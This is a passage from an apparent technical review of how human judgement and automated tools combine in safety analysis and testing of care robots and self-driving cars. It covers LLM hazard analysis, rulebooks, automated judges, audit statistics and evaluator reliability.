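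Omissions are harder to deal with than errors because a reviewer cannot see what is missing. Qi and colleagues compared ChatGPT's work with published expert analyses of an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. When ChatGPT did the whole analysis from a single instruction, it found some new unsafe control actions but missed some that the experts had found. When experts reviewed each step and asked ChatGPT further questions, the result included everything in the published analyses and more. This was the best of the arrangements they tried, but the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from ChatGPT, because no experts spent the same extra time working without it.

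The wording of the prompt also mattered. A prompt written specifically for STPA raised the proportion of correct unsafe control actions by about nine percentage points compared with a plain question. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct ones per command than a general prompt that asked ChatGPT to act as a safety expert. A team that chose its prompt by the proportion correct could therefore miss more unsafe control actions.

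### Rating the risk

The largest test so far, in *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers risk rating as well as hazard descriptions. Its 3,000 cases come from the car industry, and all concern a vehicle that accelerates when it should not. Under ISO 26262, the industry's standard for functional safety, engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. A lookup table converts the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development, or into "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

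Wu and colleagues found that nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, did this badly. The best scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that counts mistakes on rare safety levels as heavily as mistakes on common ones. Together, the models rated 14.9% of the cases that engineers had rated A, B or C as QM, and 41.0% when they had to write out their reasoning first. These mistakes are dangerous because a development team that sees "QM" has no reason to add special safety measures.

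The models also rated some hazards too high. In one case, a car is already slowing from 40 km/h and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers thought the driver could easily avoid a collision and assigned level B. A model rated the same situation as very hard to control, which raised the level to D. Wu and colleagues got better controllability ratings from a few simple rules they wrote by hand than from 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

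Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are better at describing hazards than at rating them, but the models' scores for the descriptions are uneven. The best models were almost perfect at identifying the people at risk. None scored above 0.2 out of 1 for describing the chain of events leading to the accident, often because they left out details such as the slope of the road or the distance to the car in front. In one of the paper's examples, the experts' description mentions a downhill road but the scenario as printed does not, so some low scores may be due to facts the models were never given.

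Most of the models' errors here were in estimation, which newer models may do better. The moral judgement is mainly in the lookup table, where a standards committee has already decided how much safety work each combination of harm and likelihood deserves. Software can apply the table without error only because the committee has made that decision.

### Who should go first?

A fluent draft could also make the reviewer worse at finding hazards. Siddique argues that engineers who start from a model's list tend to check the items on it instead of looking for what is missing, and to doubt any hazard that only they have noticed. For a robot that cares for elderly people at home, for example, a model might list general robotics hazards such as collisions and mechanical failures. A reviewer who starts from this list may never ask how a person with dementia would respond to a warning light.

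Siddique illustrates the effect with a simple model. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85% of the safety issues, while a language model finds 65%. If she reviews its draft, the share found between them is

0.65 + 0.35 × *s* × 0.85

where *s* is how much of her usual ability to find hazards she retains for the 35% that the draft missed. Siddique multiplies together the assumed effects of the draft's framing, the time spent checking it, her self-doubt and a shorter schedule, which gives an *s* of about 0.10. The total is then 68%, well below the 85% she would have found alone. If she finishes her own analysis first and then asks the language model what she has missed, the total is 90% on Siddique's assumptions.

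These figures are illustrations, as Siddique says, and nobody has measured *s* in safety engineering. The engineer would need an *s* of about 0.67 to do as well with the draft as she would alone, so the conclusion holds even if the true effect is much weaker than Siddique assumes. It would not hold if the language model found 90% of the issues by itself. Letting people go first is still sensible advice, particularly for ethical hazards, where a model has less published analysis to learn from. It requires little beyond the time that a careful analysis would take anyway.

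How much time machine drafting saves is unclear. Siddique mentions suppliers who claim to cut certification effort by 60% to 80%. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, also claim that their software saves engineers time and effort. But neither Diemert and Weber nor Wu and colleagues timed engineers working with and without a language model. Qi and colleagues estimated time from the number and kind of interactions, and by that estimate the arrangement that found the most unsafe control actions also took the longest. A hospital that bought such a tool to shorten its analysis might save time only by giving up the review that made the results good.

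### Deciding that something is a harm

Software can already do some of the routine work. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of error, and a language model must either fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. This prevents combinations from being missed through fatigue, although the tool can only combine the controllers and commands on its list. It also flags vague wording and missing links, and will not produce a report for distribution while errors remain unless an engineer gives a written reason. These checks would catch an untestable requirement such as "the system should be safe", but if a requirement says the robot must stop half a metre from a patient, they do not check whether that is far enough for someone who is frightened of it.

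Language models can usefully suggest hazards, unsafe control actions and people who may be at risk, if engineers list their own first and then review the model's suggestions. The evidence does not support letting the models rate risks unsupervised. Better models might change that where experts agree on the scale, but there is no such scale for deception. Experts largely agreed in the car cases, where two engineers reviewed each case and gave the same answer about 90% of the time, and a senior colleague settled the rest.

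A model could probably also propose many of the ethical hazards that the EHAZOP participants found, but deciding which hazards count is a separate task. Diemert and Weber had to do this even for a water heater. They defined the dangerous event as water hotter than 90°C and told ChatGPT that there were no others. In earlier trials without that statement, ChatGPT had raised other dangers, such as the water freezing.

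The people who decide what counts as an ethical hazard should include some of those the robot will affect, because they may recognise harms that its designers don't. The EHAZOP participants pointed out that some cultures have customs of temporary seclusion, during which an offer to arrange a video call could be disrespectful. A designer who didn't know of such a custom would count the offer as correct behaviour, and so would software that used that designer's list of losses.

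## How can human judgement be combined with automated testing?

Once people have decided which outcomes count as harms, someone has to check whether the machine produces them. A simulator can run the hospital robot through 20,000 corridor trips overnight, but a reviewer who spent two minutes on each trip would need about four months. Researchers therefore have people write or rank the norms and judge a sample of the machine's behaviour, while software searches for conflicts between the norms and for runs that violate them. Most problems arise where one side relies on the other, for example when software applies a norm in a way its writers never intended or clears a run that people would have rejected.

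### Care-robot rules that contradict each other

SLEEC rules express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms in a form that both an ethicist and a computer can read. In 2022, Beverley Townsend and colleagues published a method for writing them. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) set out the whole process in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, using a prototype care robot called ALMI as their example. ALMI helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook at home, and calls for help in an emergency.

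The people who write the rules include lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users. They start with a principle, such as respect for autonomy, and choose something observable to stand for it, such as whether the user agrees to a call for help. They match this to something the robot can detect, in this case through speech recognition. Then they write a rule with a trigger, a response, often a time limit, and any exceptions. In ordinary English, two of ALMI's rules are:

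- **Smoke rule:** when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **Fall rule:** when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose a man falls at noon and tells the robot not to call anyone. The fall rule forbids a call until 12:04. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, the smoke rule requires a call by 12:03, so the robot has to break one of the rules. If the alarm sounds at 12:03, the robot can obey both rules by calling at 12:04. People can easily miss a conflict that depends on timing, and a set of 50 rules contains 1,225 pairs to check.

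One checking program translates the rules into a notation that divides time into discrete steps. It then takes two rules at a time and searches for a sequence of events in which no robot could obey both. If it finds one, it returns the sequence and the two rules to the people who wrote the rules. If it finds none, that proves the two rules are compatible, but either could still be wrong. Three rules could also conflict even if any two of them are compatible.

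Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban in the fall rule to one minute, so that it always ends before the smoke rule's deadline. This removes the conflict, but it also means that when a man falls and there is no smoke, his refusal restrains the robot for one minute instead of four. The people writing the rule could instead keep the four minutes and add an exception for smoke alarms. Both repairs would pass the automated check, so people have to decide how long the robot should respect a refusal.

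A second program, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks the whole set of rules against two lists that people supply: behaviour the robot must avoid, and things it must still be able to do. It found a worse fault in the fall rule, which forbids the robot to call for help without the person's assent, even when the person is unconscious and most needs it. The repaired rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive, so the robot must be able to ask "Are you okay?" and detect whether anyone answers. LEGOS-SLEEC could find this fault only because someone had specified that the robot should be able to summon help for an unresponsive person. It will not detect a problem with someone who answers but is too confused by the fall to make a sensible decision, unless a person lists that case.

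Similar conflicts can arise when people change their minds. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that is monitoring a patient outdoors when new consent settings forbid outdoor tracking. Stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring his vital signs, so the controller gets stuck. LEGOS-SLEEC reports which two rules are responsible.

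Experts can find these reports hard to interpret, so *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to help them understand and resolve conflicts. This is useful, but a suggestion to shorten the ban to one minute is a decision about a man's right to refuse help, even though it may look like a bug fix. Someone who can speak for users should approve such changes.

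The same approach can test a design against its rules. In one candidate design, ALMI finished fetching ingredients before it responded to a fall. The checker returned a sequence in which five minutes passed before the call, one minute more than the rule allows. As with the agents that Dennis and colleagues verified, the proof covers a model of the robot and assumes that its sensors correctly identify who is on the floor.

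SLEEC rules also treat most conditions as either true or false. One of ALMI's rules delays a mealtime reminder if the user is "occupied", but someone half-watching television is only somewhat occupied. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes fuzzy logic, in which a condition can hold to a degree. Someone would still have to decide how occupied the user must be for the robot to delay the reminder.

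*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that SLEEC rules govern how a system responds to events, not its overall goals. A faultless set of rules for ALMI would not settle whether its user would be better off with a human visitor. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) worked out the logic of such rules in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, and they say that an ethical review of the entire system remains essential. Calinescu and colleagues would cancel a robot if its stakeholders could not agree on the rules, and would count that as a good outcome. They have no test for when a set of rules is complete, which is to be expected if McDowell is right. Calinescu and colleagues also don't report how many of these conflicts experienced reviewers would have found without the software.

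### Ranking the rules of the road

A car sometimes cannot obey every rule, even when the rules are well written. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy ranked its rules to determine which ones a car should break. Each rule *r* gives every possible outcome *x* a violation score *r*(*x*), which is zero if the car fully complies. The score for speeding might be the number of seconds above the limit. The score for hitting people might be the energy transferred to their bodies, so braking lowers the score even if the car cannot avoid a collision.

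A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking, which may be incomplete. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if

for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a higher-ranked rule *r*′ with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*).

In other words, *x* may do worse than *y* on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories (paths together with their timing).

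| Trajectory | Blocked | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| B | no | no | yes | longer than A |
| C | no | yes | no | longer than B |
| D | no | yes | no | longest |

Suppose getting past the obstacle ranks highest, a short route ranks lowest, and lane keeping and clearance rank in between, with neither above the other. Then B, C and D all beat A, and C beats D because it is shorter. B and C are incomparable, since B is better on lane keeping and C on clearance. If someone later ranks lane keeping above clearance, B wins, while the opposite ranking makes C the winner.

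Censi and colleagues see this incompleteness as an advantage. Ideally, national regulations based on public debate would set the important priorities, and developers would set the rest. But if the obstacle is a person changing a tyre, a developer who sets the remaining priorities is deciding how much room that person gets.

A strict ranking can also give strange results. In another example from Censi and colleagues, avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ranks above avoiding collisions that someone else causes, so the car hits an object in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. Taken literally, this ranking would also make the car accept a terrible crash caused by someone else to avoid a slight scrape that it would cause itself. They say their examples are simplified and are not the exact specification nuTonomy used.

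### Do drivers agree with the ranking?

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) compared a rulebook with people's choices. The researchers recruited 65 people online who had each driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. These annotators watched pairs of animated videos of a car driving through the same traffic scene in two ways, and picked the more reasonable drive. They made 40,560 choices on 1,682 pairs from 92 scenes, or about 24 per pair. The researchers combined these choices into one answer per pair, using the same kind of formula as Mbrice and colleagues' reward model.

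Experts had ranked 14 rules without seeing any of these choices. Their rulebook could not compare 118 of the pairs, so Helou and colleagues used a small decision tree trained on the choices for those pairs. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) later tested a new rulebook on the same data. They started with 19 rules, which can be ranked in more than 10³⁵ ways, so they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups.

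| Method | Agreement with the crowd's answer |
|---|---|
| Helou and colleagues' rulebook, with the decision tree | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression, trained on the choices | 79.1% |
| Chang and colleagues' rulebook | 80.9% |
| Random forest, trained on the choices | 82.3% |
| Median annotator | 84.1% |

The rulebooks did almost as well as methods that had learned from the data, and it is much easier to see why a rulebook gives the answer it does. The random forest had the highest score of any method, but in one scene both it and the logistic regression favoured hitting a pedestrian over hitting a vehicle. Of the 34 annotators, 29 chose the opposite. The rulebook cannot make this mistake, because avoiding pedestrians and cyclists is its highest rule. Average agreement is therefore a poor basis for choosing between these methods. (The five dissenters may not have wanted the pedestrian hit, since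 the animations did not always make it clear whether a collision had occurred.)

Disagreements between the rulebook and the crowd are most useful where the crowd was nearly unanimous. More than 90% of the annotators agreed on 763 of the pairs, and the rulebook with its decision tree gave the opposite answer on about 100 of these. In one pair, the car either strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road or passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. All 14 annotators preferred the straying, but the rulebook ranked keeping to the correct side above keeping a safe distance from other vehicles, so it treated a tiny violation of the first rule as worse than a large violation of the second. In another pair, none of the 14 annotators preferred the option where the car changed lanes only to keep the required distance from pedestrians on the pavement. That required distance was probably too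 large. Software can find all such pairs in seconds, and people can then decide whether to change the ranking or the threshold, or to overrule the crowd.

Overruling the crowd would sometimes be right, because the better of two drives could still be unacceptable. Only about 4% of the drives broke no rules. The scenes were also simple, with no cyclists or traffic lights, and the other road users did not react to the car.

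Chang and colleagues found that people's priorities changed with the situation. In one scene, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The rulebook favoured swerving to restore the gap, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had closed the gap themselves. When Chang and colleagues gave each scene its own ranking, agreement rose to 86.0%, although some of the increase was inevitable because they chose each ranking to fit the same answers they used to measure agreement.

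The wording of the rules also affected the results. One rule originally required the whole car to be on the correct side of the road. Requiring only the car's centre to be there changed the rulebook's ranking in 69 pairs and lowered its agreement with the crowd by two percentage points.

### Letting software look for violations

Once a rulebook exists, software can search for situations in which a car breaks it. Chang and colleagues' program varies details such as speeds and braking force, simulates the result and uses the violations it finds to choose what to try next. Each broken rule adds 2ᵐ to the run's error, where *m* is the number of lower-ranked rules. If four rules have a strict order, they add 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the highest rule adds more than breaking the other three together.

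They ran this search on two driving programs, in 200 common traffic scenarios and 27 based on reports of real collisions. Depending on the program and the type of scenario, between 77% and 99% of the runs broke at least one rule. These rates are higher than ordinary driving would produce, because the search was designed to find violations. With so many runs flagged, a broken rule is a poor reason to send a run to a human reviewer, and reviewers need the ranking to decide which runs to watch first.

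Automated checks can reveal serious faults in more realistic settings too. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes software that monitored 20 automated vehicle systems in a Chinese competition, where the vehicles drove on real roads among simulated traffic. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians on marked crossings. The researchers think many systems represent other road users mainly as objects to avoid, without any representation of who has the right of way.

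However, a test result with no violations can be misleading. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules against which its software evaluates a car, but the paper states that those for turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that can never register a violation. Someone who saw only a summary might conclude that the car always signalled correctly. An auditor can guard against this by giving the software, for each rule, a run that plainly breaks it and checking that the software reports a violation.

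### Scores that a new trajectory inherits

Rules are hard to write for rare events, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter rider falling in front of the car. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the automated vehicle company Waymo, uses people's ratings of particular trajectories instead. The dataset contains 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving.

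People rate the trajectories as follows.

1. A rater finds the moment when the car has to make an important decision.
2. Software generates up to 64 possible trajectories and narrows them down to about a dozen.
3. The rater picks three that differ from one another, including at least one good one.
4. Each trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more if several faults occur together.

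These deductions imply a value for *w*, since a major fault takes off as many points as two minor ones. A trajectory whose only fault is a near miss scores 8, the same as one that brakes needlessly and then hesitates, though many people would think the near miss much worse.

When a new driving program proposes its own trajectory for the scene, the score comes from the rated trajectories near it. Each of these has a "trust region" around it. For a car travelling at 40 km/h or more, the region extends 1 metre to either side and 4 metres forwards and backwards after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five seconds. (At walking pace, these distances are half as large.) A trajectory inside the region inherits the full rating *s*. Outside it, the score falls to

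*s* × 0.1^(*d* − 1)

where *d* is the distance from the rated trajectory divided by the size of the region, in whichever direction gives the larger result. The program takes the highest score that any of the three rated trajectories gives, averages the results for three and five seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

Suppose a rater gave 9 points to a trajectory that slows down behind a cyclist, and much less to two very different trajectories. After three seconds, a new trajectory is 1.2 metres to one side of the 9-point trajectory and 2 metres ahead of it. The sideways distance gives the larger *d*, 1.2, so the score is 9 × 0.1^0.2, or about 5.7. After five seconds, the new trajectory is back inside the region and scores 9, for an average of 7.3.

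Taking the highest score can hide a dangerous trajectory. Suppose a rater gives 10 to a trajectory that leaves a cyclist a gap of 1.2 metres, and 5 to one that leaves 0.3 metres. A new trajectory that leaves 0.4 metres is almost the same as the bad one, but it receives the 10 because it is only 0.8 metres from the good one. *NTR* (2026), which tests a driving program on the same dataset, describes the method differently and uses the rating of the closest trajectory, which would be 5. Laboratories that followed different descriptions could report different scores for the same car.

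The minimum score of 4 is a further problem. A trajectory that matches one rated 1 scores 4, the same as one unlike any the rater considered, although the first is known to be bad and the second might be fine. The minimum also limits how much one disastrous trajectory can lower the average score. If all 1,505 scenes in the test set count equally, replacing a perfect trajectory with a fatal collision lowers the average by at most 0.004.

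Xu and colleagues checked their measure by improving a driving program step by step. Its score rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they gave it relevant training data, more cameras and several attempts at each scene. This result is reassuring, but it would be better to have raters score the program's new trajectories directly and compare their scores with the inherited ones. The test is also "open-loop", meaning the program proposes a trajectory for a recorded scene but never drives it, so nobody in the scene can react.

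The highest score Xu and colleagues report is 7.99, for Poutine, a program whose developers used the same measure as a training reward. Poutine may drive better, but it may also have learned to plan paths that fall inside the measure's trust regions. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that programs trained this way can overfit to a measure's thresholds, and that people's ratings depend on their instructions and on how the scene is presented.

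### Training a judge on human verdicts

Inherited scores work only for scenes in which people have already rated something. An automated judge, a program that learns from human verdicts, can evaluate new scenes. Sun, Xie and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA built one in *DriveJudge* (2026). They looked for recordings in which human drivers had scored badly on standard driving rules, and asked annotators whether the driving was nevertheless reasonable in the circumstances. The annotators considered the driving unreasonable in 15.3% of the resulting 33,577 two-second clips.

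DriveJudge combines a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, with ordinary code. The model looks at the scene and decides which of seven rules are relevant. The code then measures how well the car complied with those rules, and averages the results:

score = Σ*gws* / Σ*gw*

Here *s* is the car's compliance with a rule, from 0 to 1, *w* is the rule's usual weight and *g* is the relevance the model assigns to the rule, also from 0 to 1. A car that crosses a lane line to get round a fallen branch might score 1 for avoiding collisions, 1 for progress and 0 for lane keeping. If the three rules are weighted equally, the average is 0.67. If the model sets *g* to 0 for lane keeping, the score rises to 1.

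The code can measure distances much more precisely than the model, but the model makes the moral judgement when it selects which rule the car may break. If the model wrongly switched off the collision rule, the same formula could give a crash a perfect score. People could prevent this by listing the rules that the model may never switch off.

Sun and colleagues tested DriveJudge on 1,083 clips, of which annotators had rejected 23.3%. Their main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen reasonable clip scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, so random scoring would give 50%. DriveJudge reached 78.9%, and the standard rules alone reached 57.7%. General-purpose models without this training did no better than the rules, with 56.6% for Gemini 3.1 and 48.6% for GPT-5.4. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard rules, because the researchers deliberately chose clips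 in which those rules gave human drivers low scores.

A hospital should ask what an automated judge's score means, because accuracy alone can be misleading. At one threshold, GPT-5.4 agreed with the annotators on 76.7% of the clips, but a judge that approved of every clip would have done equally well, since the annotators approved of 76.7% of them. DriveJudge did better, with a best accuracy of 84.0%, but about one in six of its verdicts was still wrong. That may be accurate enough to select runs for people to watch, but not to exempt the rest from human review.

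### Auditing the runs that software clears

People can estimate how much an automated judge misses by reviewing a random sample of the runs it clears. In a hypothetical audit, a hospital simulates 20,000 runs of its robot. The automated judge clears 19,000 and flags 1,000. Human evaluators review all the flagged runs and a random 300 of the cleared ones, which takes about 43 hours at two minutes per run.

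Suppose they object to none of the 300. If the true proportion of objectionable runs among those cleared is *p*, the chance of this happening is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

So the hospital can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the cleared runs, or 190, are objectionable. (This bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs reviewed.) One objection among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or 300 runs. To lower it to 0.1%, or 19 runs, the evaluators would have to review roughly 3,000 cleared runs without objecting to any.

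Even a bound of 1% may allow for more objectionable runs than the software caught. If the evaluators reject 150 of the 1,000 flagged runs, the hospital knows of 150 objectionable runs and cannot rule out another 190. The software might therefore have missed more than half of the objectionable runs, even though the evaluators found none in the sample.

The bound also doesn't rule out a much higher miss rate in a small group. Suppose that 1,900 of the cleared runs involve a patient with a walking frame. A random sample of 300 will include about 30 of these, and 30 clean runs give an upper bound of nearly 10%, or about 180 runs. So almost all of the runs the software might have missed could involve the patients who are easiest to knock over. Menon and Alexander's concern about who bears the risk therefore applies to audits too. The hospital can address it by drawing a separate sample of 300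 from this group.

The calculation assumes that evaluators recognise every objectionable run they review. If they notice only 80% of them, the upper bound rises from 190 runs to nearly 240. The calculation also treats all objectionable runs alike, whether the robot briefly blocked a doorway or broke someone's hip, and it applies only within the simulator. For example, if the simulated patients never step backwards without looking, an audit that finds no objectionable runs is no evidence of how the robot would behave around patients who do.

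### When an automated judge drifts

An automated judge's verdicts may have matched people's last year but no longer match them now. Its supplier may have updated the underlying model. The robot may have new software, so that its runs no longer resemble the ones used to train the judge. If the robot's developers used the judge's scores as a training reward, the robot may have learned behaviour that scores well but that people object to. People's standards can also change, for instance when staff get used to robots in the corridors or a new law gives patients more privacy.

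The hospital can detect a change in the judge by keeping a fixed set of runs that people have labelled and having the judge score them again after every update. This will not reveal a change in the robot, because those runs contain only the behaviour of earlier versions. Suppose a new version edges forward to hurry slow patients out of its way, which no earlier version did. The judge could agree with people on every old run and still clear all the new ones in which this happens.

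Whenever the robot's software changes, people have to review a fresh random sample of cleared runs to catch any rise in the proportion that are objectionable. A sample of 300 is much more likely to reveal a large rise than a small one. If the proportion rises to 2%, the sample will almost certainly include at least one objectionable run. If it rises only to 0.5%, which is 95 runs in 19,000, there is a more than one in five chance that the sample will include none.

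Evaluators' verdicts on these samples are also valuable for retraining the judge, but the hospital should keep some out of the training data so that it has independent verdicts for testing whether the retraining worked.

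## How reliable are human evaluators and supervisors?

The hospital's audit treats its evaluators' verdicts as correct and measures the software against them. This is reasonable only if the evaluators notice what happens in each run and judge it by a consistent standard. A supervisor who has to step in while the machine is moving must also notice what is happening and judge it consistently, but has much less time to do so.

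### How often two evaluators agree

Suppose two evaluators independently watch the same 100 runs of the hospital robot.

| | Second accepts | Second rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accepts | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First rejects | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 runs, which sounds good. But two people who accepted nearly everything without watching would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

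κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

Here *p*_o is the observed agreement, and *p*_e is the agreement expected if each evaluator gave verdicts at random but at the same overall rates. The chance that both would accept a run is 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.7656, and the chance that both would reject it is 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.0156, so *p*_e is 0.7812. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

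Kappa also depends on the share of runs that the evaluators accept. If both evaluators had accepted 43 runs, both had rejected 42, and they had disagreed on the other 15, with one accepting 8 and the other accepting 7, they would still have agreed on 85%, but kappa would have been 0.70. A hospital that reports kappa should therefore publish the whole table with it.

More worryingly, the table suggests that both evaluators missed some objectionable runs. The first rejected 12 runs and the second 13, but only 5 were the same, so they rejected 20 different runs between them. If every rejection was right and the two missed things independently, the first evaluator caught about 38% of objectionable runs (5 of the second's 13) and the second about 42% (5 of the first's 12). Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Here it gives a total of 12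 × 13 / 5, or about 31 objectionable runs, so both evaluators missed about 11.

Some of the rejections may have been wrong. Kappa doesn't show whether one evaluator looked away at the wrong moment or whether the two disagree about how close a robot may pass to someone on crutches. The hospital can find out by having them watch the 15 disputed runs again and explain their verdicts. If both saw the same 30-centimetre gap and still disagree, the hospital needs to decide on a standard. With only two raters, as in Mbrice and colleagues' driving study, it is hard to tell whose view is unusual. Even a high kappa would not prove either evaluator right, since two people trained by the manufacturer might overlook the same things.

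### When to trust an expert on risk

Evaluators who agree may still be wrong about how dangerous a robot is. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) reviews the evidence on whether experts can estimate the risk of major accidents. It distinguishes accuracy (closeness to the true value) from calibration (having the right amount of confidence). An expert is overconfident if the ranges they give with 90% confidence contain the true value only 60% of the time.

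Experts might estimate risk better than other people because they have private information, understand the causes, or are good at forecasting in general. Private information helps less with major accidents, because there are too few past cases to learn from. In one experiment, insurance underwriters did only slightly better than lay people, even when tested on the kind of mortality data they used at work. Experts on rare accidents also get little feedback, so years of experience can make them more confident without improving their estimates.

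It seems possible to demonstrate the failure rate that IEC 61508 demands at its lowest level, although Rae and Alexander cite an argument that nobody can ever demonstrate the rates that standards for safety-critical systems demand, even at that level. For a safety function that works continuously, the lowest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A fleet of 100 robots could complete 300,000 hours without a failure in about four months, which would be good evidence that it met the target. But people would have been exposed to the robots by then, so whoever approved them would have had to rely on something else. Rae and Alexander say that an expert in this position is really endorsing the design and the process behind it, even if she states her endorsement as a probability.

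They conclude that experts may deserve special trust when they judge well-understood, local causes. The hospital should listen to an engineer about the robot's stopping distance on a wet floor. It has less reason to trust her estimate of how often visitors will step backwards without looking, unless she has spent a lot of time observing people in hospital corridors. Her expertise gives her no special authority over *w*, and she cannot learn the right value from feedback.

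The evidence against experts also has weaknesses. Rae and Alexander describe a review of eight studies that compared experts with lay people, none of which measured whether the estimates were accurate. The "experts" in one influential early study included a geographer, a lawyer and a biochemist. These studies give little reason to assume that experts are better at estimating rare risks, but they don't rule it out.

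Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) are more optimistic about the Classical Model, a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers only the organisers know. Scientists used it to advise on the long volcanic eruption in Montserrat. Critics object that a good score may reflect skill at expressing uncertainty more than knowledge of volcanoes. Roger Cooke, who developed the method, replies that it is meant to reward that skill. Cooke and colleagues point to a review that cross-validated 33 professional studies by testing the weights on questions that had not been used to set them. This check is useful, but it can use only questions with known answers, so it cannot establish that an expert who did well on them will also be right about a new robot's rarest accidents.

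### Judging people and machines differently

Evaluators may also be influenced by whether they think a person or a machine is in charge. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked online participants in the United States and Canada to rate, from 1 to 5, how appropriate it was for various decision-makers to make life-and-death choices.

| Decision | Person | Machine |
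|---|---|---|
| Driving, no outcome given | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole, no outcome given | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Bigman and Gray's participants objected to a machine making a medical decision even when it chose the same treatment as a doctor and the patient, a child, recovered. Statistical analysis linked the objection to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. In one experiment about a drone strike, the description said that the officer had compassion and the computer had none, which might have produced the result by itself. Bigman and Gray repeated the experiment without those words, and participants still rated the officer higher (2.77, against 1.65 for the computer). *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li,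 2025) reports two experiments, with 254 and 269 participants, in which people also preferred human drivers to AI in crash dilemmas.

The aversion depended on how Bigman and Gray asked the question. When participants chose between a doctor and a computer that each had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer. That rose to 72% when the computer's success rate was 95%. But when other participants rated a single decision-maker, a higher success rate made no significant difference to their ratings, even though the description gave the average doctor's rate for comparison. A hospital that asks whether its robot is acceptable should therefore show evaluators the human porters' record next to the robot's.

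Outcomes also affect people's judgements. In another drone experiment, some participants read that the missile had killed a terrorist and slightly injured a few bystanders. Others read that it had missed him and killed four children. Those who read about the better outcome thought it more appropriate for the officer or computer to have made the decision (an average of 3.08, against 2.37), although both groups read about the same decision, made on the same information. Evaluators of test runs could easily make the same mistake. If a robot cuts across a doorway at full speed and nobody happens to come out, the run looks fine. To avoid this, the hospital could stop the video just before the outcome and ask evaluators for their verdict then.

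Bigman and Gray asked people who should decide, but studies that ask people to judge the act itself give less consistent results. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) told 195 undergraduates about a railway worker or an AI program that either did or didn't divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The students blamed the AI more than the worker (44 against 32 on a 100-point scale), whether or not it diverted the trolley, but they did not rate its behaviour as significantly more wrong or less permissible. In a second experiment, where the only way to save the five was to push someone off a footbridge, the students' ratings depended on whether the agent pushed and hardly at all on whether it was human.

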